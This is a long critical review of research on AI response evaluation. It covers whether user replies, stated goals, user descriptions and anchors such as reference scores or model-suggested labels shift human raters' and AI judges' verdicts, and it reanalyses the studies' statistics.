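*Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) covers about 5,000 conversations that users rated from 1 to 5. Three annotators also rated transcripts on the same scale, from the user's perspective. Although they could read what users had said throughout the conversation, their average rating was only 2.7, lower than the users' average. The researchers think the annotators applied stricter criteria. The fall in usefulness scores in the film study could therefore have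 brought workers closer to the film seekers' views, or it could have pushed their scores below those views.

The film study also tested gpt-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, as an AI judge. Seeing the reply lowered the correlation between its ratings and the experts', from 0.63 to 0.52 for relevance and from 0.45 to 0.41 for usefulness. The relevance instructions used when the reply was included gave the scale as 1–3 in one place and 0–100 in another, which may have contributed to the drop in relevance correlation. The model is now years out of date, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

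### Do replies make raters agree more?

Siro and colleagues report that seeing the user's reply improves agreement among workers when a request is ambiguous or complex. Their overall figures give this little support, because kappa fell for three of the four qualities. They base the claim on a separate analysis of the responses that workers had disagreed about most.

The researchers measured disagreement on each response by the standard deviation of the three workers' scores, then split the responses at the median into a high-disagreement half and a low-disagreement half. For each criterion, 48 to 50 responses were in the high-disagreement half when workers could not see the user's reply. When workers could see it, 18 of these were in the low-disagreement half for relevance, 22 for usefulness, 25 for interestingness and 19 for explanation quality. The researchers present this as an improvement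 in at least 30% of cases.

But this would happen even if the reply had no effect. With only three workers per response, a large spread is often due to chance, such as one unusually strict rater, and a new set of workers would have a different spread. If the two sets of spreads were unrelated, about 25 of the 50 high-disagreement responses would land in the lower half the second time. None of the four counts is higher than that.

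If the researchers took a new median for the second version, as their description suggests, then as many responses entered the high-disagreement half as left it. For example, if each half has 50 responses and 22 leave the high-disagreement half, another 22 must move into it. Workers disagreed more about those 22, relative to the rest, when they had the reply.

The researchers also read the 22 usefulness cases and found replies that clarified vague requests or helped workers who didn't know the film. This is plausible, but they looked only at cases where disagreement had fallen. In the *Nightmare on Elm Street* example, the reply changed the workers' scores much more than their agreement. The average dropped from about 62 to 35, while the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank only from 15 points to 10. A fair test would pick out the ambiguous requests before anyone looked at the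 scores. This sample was poorly suited to such a test because the researchers had deliberately chosen explicit, straightforward requests.

### How often replies to AI assistants contain a verdict

People rarely rate the AI assistants they use. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied about 36,000 messages that 372 Google developers sent to a coding assistant. The developers clicked thumbs up or down for 0.6% of turns. A language model detected positive or negative feeling in about 8% of their messages, and nearly all of it was negative. Replies therefore provide much more feedback than buttons, although most express no feeling.

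The share is much higher if corrections and second attempts count as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations from the public WildChat and LMSYS collections. They also counted rephrased requests and requests for missing details as feedback. By that definition, more than half of later user messages contained feedback, and praise was rare.

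Outright complaints are only a small part of how users show dissatisfaction. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) searched 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant for signs of dissatisfaction. They found 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones, but only 199 complaints and 65 clicks on the dislike button. An annotator who sees the next message will therefore more often see the user repeat or rephrase a request than complain about the response.

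Still, raters who can't see the user's reply can miss a lot. Hong and colleagues gave 26 language models the conversation up to the response and asked them to predict the user's feedback. All 26 predicted positive feedback too often. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89% of the responses that got positive feedback but only 62% of those that got negative feedback.

### How replies mislead

Readers can agree about what a reply means without knowing how the user felt. Two researchers on Liu and colleagues' team separately sorted messages from 54 of the conversations into positive, negative and no feedback, with a kappa of 0.74. In the Google study, the language model's labels matched those of two researchers 75% of the time, but those researchers were also interpreting someone else's words. Nam and colleagues could compare the model's positive and negative labels with the developers' own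 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for only 32 turns, and they found a significant association.

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used a better benchmark, 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which the users themselves had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came right after one of those responses. The researchers tested whether models could identify these messages. The score was roughly the share of flagged messages that were correct, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds, so random guessing would score 17.8%. With only the user's message to read, the best model scored 33% and GPT-5.1, a much larger model, scored 26%.

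The best model, a small one that the researchers had trained for the task, scored 32% when it read only the assistant's response, and adding the user's reply barely helped. GPT-5.1 scored 20% with the response alone, did better with the reply alone, and fell back to 20% with both. In one conversation about programming, the user's next message was just a line of code, and the model mistook the change of topic for dissatisfaction. The sample is small, and human raters may read such messages better than these models did, but they would still have to work out what a message like "SHORTER" implies about the previous answer.

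A user's politeness can cause the opposite error, where a failed attempt is judged successful. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a small language model practised online shopping and learned each night from the attempts that a second model judged successful from the user's reaction. Language models worded the users' reactions. In one case, the shopping model bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The second model gave this reaction the top score. In three of five runs, a few such mistakes on the first night were enough to ruin the shopping model.

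Kongsilp then had the second model check whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result before scoring it. On recorded reactions, the model then mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8%. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70% before. Evaluators could ask human raters to make the same check before giving a usefulness score.

Interpreting the user's reply more accurately doesn't help when the user doesn't know whether the task succeeded. In Kongsilp's customer service test, the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the database that the agent was supposed to update. The second model read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it chose to learn from were failures where the customer had thanked the agent. Nam and colleagues raise the same problem for real developers, who may be happy with code that is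 subtly wrong. People looking for film recommendations usually know whether they have seen a film, so the ReDial results may overstate how trustworthy replies are for code, medical questions or any other answer that the user can't check.

Users can also approve of responses that an evaluator wouldn't want to reward. Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise models for not refusing inappropriate requests, and that some used praise to coax models into harmful tasks. A reply may also refer to an earlier answer rather than the latest one.

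Finally, a user's reply reacts to one particular response, so it is awkward to use as evidence about any other. Liu and colleagues took requests from LMSYS that had led to negative feedback and had a stronger model answer them again, once with the user's feedback and once without. An AI judge then compared the two new answers. It preferred the answer written with the feedback in 19% of cases when it saw only the original request, and in 48% when it also saw the feedback.

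## Do stated goals and user backgrounds change which response raters prefer?

A stated goal or a fact about the user applies to any response, unlike a user's reply, so evaluators can use it to compare two responses. This information can reverse a rater's choice when each response suits a different kind of user. But in the largest experiment with ordinary requests to AI models, telling human raters about the user didn't change which model they preferred overall in any of the three pairs tested. Their overall preference changed in two pairs when the models had also received the information before responding.

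### What a vague question leaves open

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) opens with the query "Is coffee good for you?" The query is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out facts about the user or the purpose that a good answer depends on. A response that lists antioxidants and mental alertness may satisfy most people, but it could be unacceptable to someone with hypertension (high blood pressure). A rater who sees only the question can't tell whether the user has hypertension.

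Such queries are common in tests of AI models. Malaviya and colleagues sampled 3,580 queries from five data sets and had GPT-4o classify them, allowing more than one label per query. It labelled 76% open-ended, 19% subjective, 18% incomplete and 2% ambiguous. An open-ended request such as "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" is reasonable, but a beginner and an expert would want different summaries.

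Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, describe how an ideal rater would handle missing facts. The rater considers each situation the user might be in, works out how much better response A is than response B in that situation, and weights the result by how likely the situation is:

advantage of A over B = sum of (probability of each situation × advantage of A in that situation)

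Suppose response A lists the benefits of coffee and response B adds a long warning about blood pressure. A is better by 1 point for a healthy user, and B is better by 2 points for a user with hypertension. A rater who thinks that 30% of the people asking have hypertension calculates A's expected advantage as 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 and chooses A. Another rater, who puts the share at 40%, gets 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 and chooses B. The raters agree on how well each response serves each kind of user and disagree only on how likely the user is to have hypertension. If they are told that the user has it, both choose B.

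Pitis and colleagues also derive a limit on the error when a rater assumes one particular situation. They had in mind reward models, which score responses during training, but the reasoning also applies to people:

error ≤ error in judging for the true situation + difference between the rater's verdicts for the true and the assumed situation

Accurate context removes the second term. Inaccurate context can make it larger than it would have been if the rater had guessed.

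To know whether context is accurate, researchers need to know what the user wanted. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research agents, handles this by starting with complete queries. It then removes the scope, or obscures the technical terms or the user's preferences, and scores the answers against the complete version. Malaviya and colleagues started with queries that were already vague, so they had to invent the missing facts.

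### Inventing a user for each query

The context consists of questions that an assistant might ask and the user's answers. For the coffee query, the assistant asks whether the user has hypertension, and the user says yes. For a five-day trip around Switzerland, the questions cover the budget, preferred activities and who else is coming.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each labelled which of the 3,580 queries needed context, and the experiment used the 1,881 that all three picked. Each model also wrote up to ten follow-up questions per query, with a set of possible answers to each question. The researchers took one model's list at random and kept only the questions that all three models rated as important, an average of 9.3 per query. GPT-4o then chose one answer to each question so that the answers were consistent with each other.

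The researchers had 251 people check the lists for 154 of the queries, with three people per query. By majority vote, they considered about 76% of the questions important, so roughly two questions in a typical list of nine seemed unimportant to people even though all three models had approved them. They found about 90% of the answer sets realistic, 80% diverse and 75% complete. The check did not cover the combination of answers that GPT-4o selected, and nobody asked the people who had sent the queries.

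The experiment compared three pairs of models, with the models in each pair ranked next to each other on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on AI responses. The evaluation had three versions. In the ordinary version, neither the models nor the raters saw any context. In the second, only the raters saw it. In the third, both saw it, and the models received it with the query.

For each pair and each version, three people compared the responses to each of 100 queries, giving 2,700 ratings. The raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and earned $1.75 per comparison. Each could judge up to three queries. They chose one response or declared a tie, then explained their choice. Five AI judges made the same comparisons, but none judged its own responses.

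### The winner changed when the responses changed

Each cell gives the percentages of queries that the first model won, that the second model won and that ended in a tie. A majority vote decided each query, and the percentages exclude queries without a majority.

| Models | Who saw the context | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o vs Gemini 1.5 Flash | Nobody | 40.2 / 48.8 / 11.0 | 39.1 / 53.0 / 7.9 |
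| | Raters | 40.9 / 50.5 / 8.6 | 53.7 / 46.0 / 0.3 |
| | Raters and models | 52.7 / 33.0 / 14.3 | 68.1 / 31.8 / 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet vs Llama 3.1 405B | Nobody | 58.8 / 37.5 / 3.8 | 47.4 / 47.1 / 5.6 |
| | Raters | 45.9 / 36.5 / 17.6 | 44.9 / 54.6 / 0.6 |
| | Raters and models | 55.6 / 24.4 / 20.0 | 75.3 / 24.5 / 0.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B vs Jamba 1.5 Large | Nobody | 38.8 / 54.1 / 7.1 | 55.2 / 39.2 / 5.7 |
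| | Raters | 36.7 / 50.0 / 13.3 | 46.7 / 52.9 / 0.4 |
| | Raters and models | 49.4 / 34.5 / 16.1 | 63.9 / 35.9 / 0.2 |

The rows marked "Nobody" and "Raters" show how context affected raters, since the models saw only the query in both. Raters chose the same overall winner in each pair, with or without context. Leaving out ties, GPT-4o won 45% of queries and Gemma won 42%, whether or not raters saw context. Only Claude's share changed noticeably when they did, falling from 61% to 56%, and ties in that pair rose from 3.8% to 17.6%.

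The context may have changed individual verdicts even though the totals stayed stable. If ten verdicts had switched to GPT-4o and ten others to Gemini, the score would have been the same. Malaviya and colleagues do not report how many verdicts changed.

Comparing "Raters" with "Raters and models" isolates the effect of context on the responses, because people saw the context in both versions but the models had it only in the second. Excluding ties, GPT-4o's share rose from 45% to 62%, Claude's from 56% to 69% and Gemma's from 42% to 59%, so GPT-4o and Gemma overtook their rivals. In each pair, the model that gained ranked one place higher on Chatbot Arena and was apparently better at using a list of conditions. This is useful to evaluators, but it is a finding about the models and doesn't show that context changed anyone's opinion of a given response.

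Malaviya and colleagues conclude that context can reverse rankings. Their example is GPT-4o's win when both the models and the raters had context. A fourth version, in which only the models had context, would have helped explain that win. If raters had still preferred GPT-4o's tailored responses, the win would not have depended on giving them the context.

Chance could also explain most of the nine human results. The percentages imply that each result comes from 80 to 93 queries. GPT-4o lost to Gemini by 33 queries to 40 without context and won by 48 to 30 when everyone had it. Only Claude's 50–22 win over Llama is clearly beyond chance.

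Across the three pairs combined, the higher-ranked models won 49% of the decided queries without context, 47% when only the raters had it and 63% when the models had it too. The rise to 63% is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The difference between 49% and 47% is well within chance, although samples of this size could also hide a real shift of several points. So giving context only to the raters probably had less effect, if any, on their average choice of model than giving it to the models too.

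### Agreement rose a little

Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the share of raters who chose the most popular option on each query. When only the raters had context, human agreement rose from 70.7% to 75.0% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, from 66.0% to 71.3% for Claude and Llama, and from 71.3% to 74.0% for Gemma and Jamba. None of these gains was statistically significant. When the models also had the context, the gains over the condition without context were 5.3, 8.7 and 3.0 points respectively, and only the gain for Claude and Llama was significant.

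This measure makes agreement look high, since three people who each picked "first", "second" or "tie" at random would average 63%. The published percentages imply that, for GPT-4o and Gemini without context, all three raters agreed on 30 of the 100 queries and all chose different options on 18. When the raters had context, they were unanimous on 32 and split three ways on 7. For this pair, then, context mainly reduced three-way splits and added few unanimous verdicts. The gain for Claude and Llama looks more like real consensus, with unanimous verdicts rising from 18 to 29.

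Ties became more common in most of the versions with context. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people see less reason to choose when both responses use the context well. That explanation makes sense when the models had the context. When they didn't, both responses may have been generic and missed the same conditions, in which case it was reasonable to rate them as equally unsuitable.

The paper also reports much higher agreement, between 77% and 83%, on queries where one response met at least one more condition than the other. The title of the table with these figures refers to human raters, but the row without context (68.03, 64.00 and 73.22) mistakenly repeats the AI judges' results. With the human figures, the gains when only raters had context are 11 to 13 points, rather than the 9 to 15 given in the paper.

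Even with the right numbers, the comparison would be uneven, because the rows with context include only queries where the responses clearly differed, while the row without context includes all queries. Raters might have agreed just as often on the clearer cases without being told anything about the user.

### Raters with context also had a checklist

Raters in the ordinary version read two responses and chose one. Raters with context first marked whether each response satisfied each follow-up answer. With an average of 9.3 follow-up answers and two responses, they made nearly 19 decisions before choosing, for the same $1.75.

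The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing about the user from the effect of filling in a checklist. The checklist may have made people read more carefully, and any sensible list of questions could improve their judgement that way. It may also have encouraged them to count the conditions a response met instead of weighing their importance. A response about coffee that has the length, tone, format and level of detail the user asked for but ignores the hypertension would meet four of the five conditions, while one that gets only the medical advice right would meet one.

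Scoring by checklist and scoring by overall impression can produce quite different rankings even when the same people do both. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) analysed a data set of five AI responses to each of 50 instructions. Three experts gave every response an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about each part of the instruction. Kendall's tau between the overall scores and the share of "yes" answers was only about 0.53 to 0.55. If there were no ties, that would mean the two methods put about 77% of pairs in the same order. Huynh and colleagues point out that the share of "yes" answers treats all the conditions in an instruction as equally important.

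Malaviya and colleagues let raters choose the response with fewer ticks on the checklist. The paper doesn't report how often raters did this, though that figure would be a good indication of whether they were weighing the user's needs or adding up ticks.

The checklist also complicates the finding that raters and AI judges gave "surface-level" reasons, such as style, tone and length, 5 to 7 percentage points less often when they had context. GPT-4o sorted their explanations into surface-level reasons and "content-level" reasons, such as correctness and completeness. Malaviya and colleagues take this drop as a sign that context helps evaluators look past style.

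But their content-level category includes "context adherence", which raters without context had no reason to mention. Raters who have just checked nine conditions will naturally mention them. Many of the conditions also concern style, so a comment like "uses the bullet points the user wanted" is about both formatting and the user's needs, and the result depends on which one GPT-4o counted. The shift in reasons is plausible, but part of it may come from how the categories were defined.

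### AI judges changed their verdicts more

When only the AI judges received the context, the winner changed in all three pairs of models. GPT-4o went from losing by 14 points to winning by 8, and Gemma went from winning by 16 to losing by 6. Llama went from almost level with Claude to 10 points ahead. When the models received the context too, Claude and Gemma took the lead again.

The AI judges also agreed with each other more, by 7.8 to 10.6 points when only they had the context and by 2.7 to 10.9 points when the models had it too. All six gains were significant, partly because the AI judges covered the full set of queries while people covered 100 per pair. The AI judges' 2.7-point gain was significant, while a 5.3-point gain among people was not.

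The researchers changed the AI judges' instructions when they added context. Without context, the judges had to choose the better response. With context, they had to check each follow-up answer and then choose the response that "incorporates more of the constraints from the context" and is the most relevant and complete. A judge that followed both sets of instructions perfectly could reverse its verdict because of this change alone. This may be one reason the AI judges reacted more strongly than people did.

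*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clearer scoring instructions made AI judges agree more with each other but not with people. Higher agreement among AI judges therefore doesn't show that they came closer to human views.

### When the right answer depends on the goal

Most of the follow-up answers in *Contextualized Evaluations* probably didn't favour either response, since neither model had seen those answers. Pitis and colleagues built a data set in which each item has one request, two good responses and two contexts, and each context makes a different response the better one.

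In one item, the user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response draws on nutrition and the history of Hawaiian pizza, and the other on sales and supply chains. The first is better if the user is a student working on a project for a nutrition class, and the second is better if the student is entering a business competition. A rater who doesn't know what the essay is for has no good reason to prefer either.

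GPT-4 Turbo wrote the responses and contexts, then rejected items where the preference wasn't clear. The final data set has 11,167 pairs. To check the data, the researchers judged 200 items without seeing the intended answers. In 100 of these, the context was written as short criteria, and in the other 100 it was written as a scenario. They chose the intended response 97% of the time with criteria and 95% with scenarios.

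This shows that people can reverse their preference when they know the user's goal. It gives little evidence of how often they would do so in an ordinary evaluation, because Pitis and colleagues selected items for clear reversals and deliberately made them easy. They also did the checking themselves, knowing how the data set worked. Crowd workers who didn't expect the context to determine which response was better might pay less attention to it.

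A preference can also matter in one situation and not in another. *PairPref* (2026) tests AI models on this by pairing the same request and lasting preference with two situations, one where the preference should shape the answer and one where the model should set it aside. If a checklist treats every stated preference as a condition to meet, human raters don't get to decide whether the preference applies.

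Ordinary raters usually prefer a reply that fits a stated goal, though not always. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, wrote scenarios in which someone asks for an opinion on their own work, such as a poem. Each scenario gave the responder's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and most also gave a goal, which was to be informative, to make the other person feel good, or both. People and AI models wrote the replies. A group of 156 evaluators then chose between a reply written for the scenario's goal and one written for a different goal but the same true opinion. They preferred the matching reply 66% of the time when people had written both, and 75% of the time when an AI model had.

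Every evaluator saw the goal, so we can't compare them directly with people who didn't, but the design partly makes up for this. An evaluator who ignored the goal and always picked the nicer reply would tend to be right when the goal was kindness and wrong when it was information. If the mismatched replies came evenly from the other goals, that evaluator would be right 50% of the time on average. The actual results were 16 and 25 points higher, which is good evidence that many evaluators took the goal into account.

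Raters still went against the goal in about a third of their choices between human-written replies. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that some paid little attention to the scenario and picked whichever reply sounded nicer. Others may have picked the better-written reply, since two different people wrote them. The goal also belonged to the speaker, not the person asking. The experiment therefore shows that raters can apply a purpose they are given, which is easier than working out what would help a user.

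### Descriptions of the user

A rater who is given a user's background instead of a goal has to infer what that user would want. To test the effect of backgrounds, Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate the same GPT-4o responses for different kinds of user. Gemini gave higher ratings for people with a basic understanding of the topic than for experts. It also rated the responses as more suitable for Western, better-off and young or middle-aged users.

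People then rated responses to 75 of these queries, 25 for each of three attributes. Their ratings correlated moderately with Gemini's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53), but only weakly for economic situation (0.28). Without ratings from people in the groups concerned, we cannot tell whether the human ratings or Gemini's better reflect what suits them.

Much larger reversals appear when the description includes the user's preferences. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had AI judges compare answers to programming problems on behalf of four imaginary users. On the original problems, the judges preferred GPT-5.1 to the smaller GPT-OSS-20B 91% of the time for an advanced developer and 3% for a beginner. The researchers noticed that GPT-5.1 tended to be concise, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its solutions like a tutor.

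The descriptions stated what each user liked in a response, and the researchers gave each quality a weight from 1 to 5, so the AI judges had little need to infer preferences from the user's experience. Six graduate students also judged a small sample for the beginner and the advanced developer. On 24 comparisons with the original problems, they agreed with each other 94% of the time and with the AI judges 89% of the time. But Itzhak and colleagues had chosen short comparisons on which at least two AI judges agreed, so high agreement was likely. They consider the results inconclusive for another eight comparisons, which used prompts rewritten for each user.

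Agreement was much lower in a larger study with ordinary raters. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), Prolific workers, two per pair, read 175 pairs of conversations and judged which system the user would find more satisfying. The criteria included how well the system suited the user's way of communicating, but not whether it completed the task. The two workers agreed only 47.4% of the time, for a kappa of 0.19. They answered "about the same" in 22% of ratings, whereas the two AI judges did so for 0.6% and 7.4% of the pairs. The researchers conclude that the AI judges follow human opinion when there is a clear winner, but for many pairs the workers did not agree that there was one.

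People may also care less about personalisation than AI judges do. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, three annotators compared an ordinary response with one written for a particular user. They gave a separate score for each of the user's relevant attributes, on a scale where 3 is neutral and higher scores favour the personalised response. Their scores averaged 3.18, close to neutral, even though each question pointed them to a fact about the user that was supposed to matter. The AI judge Llama 3.3 70B averaged 4.02, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.38 with the annotators' scores.

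## Do raters anchor on the information they are given?

Raters shift their judgments strongly towards a score, label or verdict that someone else supplies, and they often follow it when it is wrong. Search results and quotations mislead them less. It is less clear whether raters anchor on a conversation summary or a statement of the user's need, because these usually contain no verdict and the main anchoring experiments tested other kinds of help.

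### How anchoring differs from learning

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made anchoring famous with *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They described a mental shortcut in which people estimate a number by starting from a value they already have and adjusting it. Such shortcuts save effort and usually work, but they lead to predictable errors.

In one of their experiments, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. According to *Anchoring and Adjustment*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, the median estimate was 45% among people who saw the wheel stop at 65 and 25% among people who saw it stop at 10. A simple model describes the pull:

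final estimate = own estimate + w × (number shown − own estimate)

Here w is the weight people give to the number they see. If both groups would otherwise have made the same estimates, the 20-point gap between them equals w × (65 − 10), so w is about 0.36. The wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations, so w should have been zero.

Raters may also change an estimate because they have learned something, and how much weight they should give the information depends on how reliable it is. *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation* (Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz, 2015) mentions an experiment in which the listed price of a property affected what people were willing to pay, even if they were experts. A listed price contains some information about a property, so buyers should give it some weight, and only the excess is anchoring. Most supplementary context is more like the listed price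 than the wheel. For example, a rater who lowers the usefulness score of *The Notebook* after reading that the user has already seen it is using relevant information.

Learning from information and anchoring on it are easier to tell apart when the information is false, because only learning should depend on whether it is true. But raters need to be able to notice the error. If they see only a false note about the user, they have no reason to doubt it, so following it is sensible. If the conversation on the same screen contradicts the note and they still follow it, they have given the note too much weight.

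A more accurate rating doesn't prove that the rater has learned anything. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, which Shokouhi and colleagues also describe, people had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 for people whose list began with 1, and 2,250 for those whose list began with 8. The correct answer is 40,320, so the second group came closer, but only because their anchor happened to be higher.

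### Earlier ratings as anchors

Raters can also create their own anchors as they work. Shokouhi and colleagues tested this with 400 Bing queries and three web pages per query. One group of 81 assessors graded only the third page. Two other groups graded one of the first two pages and then the third. Three people in each group graded each page as "Bad", "Good" or "Perfect", and the study used the majority label.

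Assessors who had just graded a page "Good" or "Perfect" were more likely to give the next page the same label than assessors who saw that page alone. After a "Bad" page, they were less likely to say "Bad" again. The comparison covers the same pages, which rules out the explanation that some queries return several good results in a row. The effect was by far the strongest after "Good". The published p-values for the other two labels, 0.003 and 0.009, are too small for the test the researchers describe. With the two degrees of freedom they state, the values would be about 0.012 and 0.034, which still suggests an effect but less strongly.

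Anchors can also push ratings in the opposite direction. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Scholer and others in which people began with 20 documents of high, medium or low quality. Those who started with good documents graded the next 28 about 0.3 points lower, on a four-point scale, than those who started with poor ones. Shokouhi and colleagues think both results can be true. A long run of good documents may change what a rater expects of a good document, while a single one may only create an expectation about the next.

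*The Crowd is Made of People* also looks for anchoring in everyday work at Bing, using more than 300,000 labels from almost 600 people. The researchers divided the labels into sessions and compared each label with the first one in its session. When the first label was "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely than usual to be "perfect". When it was "bad", later labels were 9% more likely to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect". The queries and pages came up in random order, so raters could learn nothing about the later pages from the first one.

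Some of that pattern could come from differences between raters, since a lenient person is likely to start with a high label and keep giving them. But leniency would affect the whole session equally, whereas the tendency to repeat the first label was strongest on the second item and disappeared some time after the tenth. That decline is better evidence of anchoring than the percentages are.

If the same thing happened in *Context Does Matter*, a worker's first label could have influenced many of their later labels in a batch of ten tasks. A random order stops this influence from favouring any particular system, but the influence still makes individual ratings less reliable.

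### A reference reply with a score of 100

When raters see a good reply with a score attached, they give higher scores to the replies they are rating. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) divided 77 Mechanical Turk workers among four versions of a rating task. Each worker read 50 short conversations from Reddit and rated three chatbots' replies for readability and coherence (how well they fitted the topic and context). In two versions, workers also saw a reference reply that the researchers had given 100 points for each quality. The versions also differed in whether workers answered both questions on one screen or each on its own screen.

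| Questions on the screen | Reference reply | Mean rating | Readability ICC | Coherence ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | No | 58.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Both | Yes | 72.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| One at a time | No | 61.25 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| One at a time | Yes | 69.02 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The reference moved the mean about a third of the way from 59 to 100 when workers saw both questions at once, and a fifth of the way when they saw one at a time. Agreement rose in three of the four comparisons and fell slightly for readability when workers answered one question at a time. For coherence, agreement rose most in the version where workers had hardly agreed without the reference.

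Santhanam and colleagues attribute both changes to anchoring, but the rating method could also explain them. Workers could enter any number, so without a reference one worker might give a good reply 50 and another might give it 90. Telling everyone that a particular reply is worth 100 gives them a common scale. Earlier researchers had recommended the method because it made ratings more consistent, so at least part of the convergence may be its intended effect.

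The reference reply also showed workers what a good reply might look like. Workers who ignored the number still had a reason to score a chatbot near 100 if its reply compared well with the reference. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the number or the text caused the effect, because workers always saw both.

They also didn't test a low number. If ratings had fallen with a reference worth 50, that would have ruled out the idea that seeing an example just makes people more generous. But it wouldn't have proved anchoring, since anyone using the scale as instructed should then halve all their scores. A more convincing test would give raters a number they know is unrelated to the scale, like the one from the wheel of fortune.

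The researchers also report that people who had talked to chatbots before were more susceptible to the anchor. With both questions on one screen, those people gave mean ratings of 80 with the reference and 48 without it. But each version had only five such people, and the pattern reversed when the questions appeared one at a time. The results for all 77 workers are more reliable, and they show that a scored example can change both the level of ratings and how much raters agree. The experiment had no independent measure of the replies' quality, so it can't show whether the new ratings are worse.

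### Labels suggested by a model

A suggested label influences people more directly because they only have to accept it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with preregistered hypotheses, 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. The annotators labelled quotes from community discussions by theme, a different task from rating AI responses but often just as subjective.

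The main data set was 200 quotes from New Yorkers about health and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five people labelled each quote using a list of 20 themes, such as "mistrust or skepticism" and "getting back to normal", and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided. Three other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text marked as AI-generated, or as answers already highlighted on the form.

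A majority of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested themes when they could not see the suggestions, and 81–87% when they could, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. All five annotators chose 8% of the themes without seeing the suggestions and 28–38% when they saw them. Agreement therefore rises when several people see the same suggestions, whether or not the suggestions are right.

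The aided annotators also felt more confident about the task and believed they understood the community's concerns better. They failed the comprehension checks about as often as the other annotators. But the researchers chose those checks from questions on which nearly all annotators had agreed in a preliminary test, so passing them shows that people were paying attention but not that they would reject a doubtful suggestion on a harder quote.

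The suggestions did not save time either. Annotators averaged 54 seconds per quote when unaided and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions. They also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for part of the difference.

This matters for evaluation because developers often use human labels as the answer key for a model. A common score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are in the key) and recall (the share of the key's labels that the model found):

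F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose GPT-4 assigns a theme to ten quotes and unaided people assign it to ten, with five in common. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 is 0.5. If people then see GPT-4's suggestions, accept three that they would have missed and drop three quotes that GPT-4 didn't choose, eight quotes match and F1 rises to 0.8. The score rises because people changed the answer key to be closer to GPT-4's answers, which stayed the same.

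Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 themes rose from 0.47 against the unaided labels to 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. When they repeated the test with Llama 3.1's suggestions, its F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The suggestions also changed the conclusions someone might draw from the discussions. Unaided annotators identified 4 quotes in which people based their decisions on data, compared with 19 when annotators had GPT-4's help.

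The scores may be higher partly because GPT-4 pointed out themes that people had overlooked. Community workers had written the list of themes and used it themselves, but the researchers took the crowd's labels made without suggestions as their standard. So we know how far the suggestions moved the labels and how much they inflated the models' scores relative to that standard, but not how many of the new labels were mistakes.

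In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) asked Mechanical Turk workers whether documents were relevant to a topic and compared their answers with expert labels. He showed some workers how earlier workers had voted. When he invented the votes, workers followed them regardless of the correct answer, although they showed little bias when the votes were almost evenly split. When he showed real votes, accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, because early mistakes attracted more votes. In a larger test with 4,500 pairs of topics and documents, accuracy was 69% when workers could see earlier votes and 79% when they couldn't.

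The real votes accurately showed what others thought, and most of those people were probably right. But each worker who followed the votes added less independent evidence to the total. The same would happen if evaluators showed each rater the previous rater's score for an AI response. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) found in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that earlier scores also influenced AI judges' ratings.

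### Verdicts, reasons and evidence

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared different kinds of help for people recruited on Prolific to judge whether individual sentences in AI responses were accurate. An assistant built on Gemini 1.5 Pro had already searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and reached a verdict. The researchers also measured the assistant's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and counting how often it gave the same verdict.

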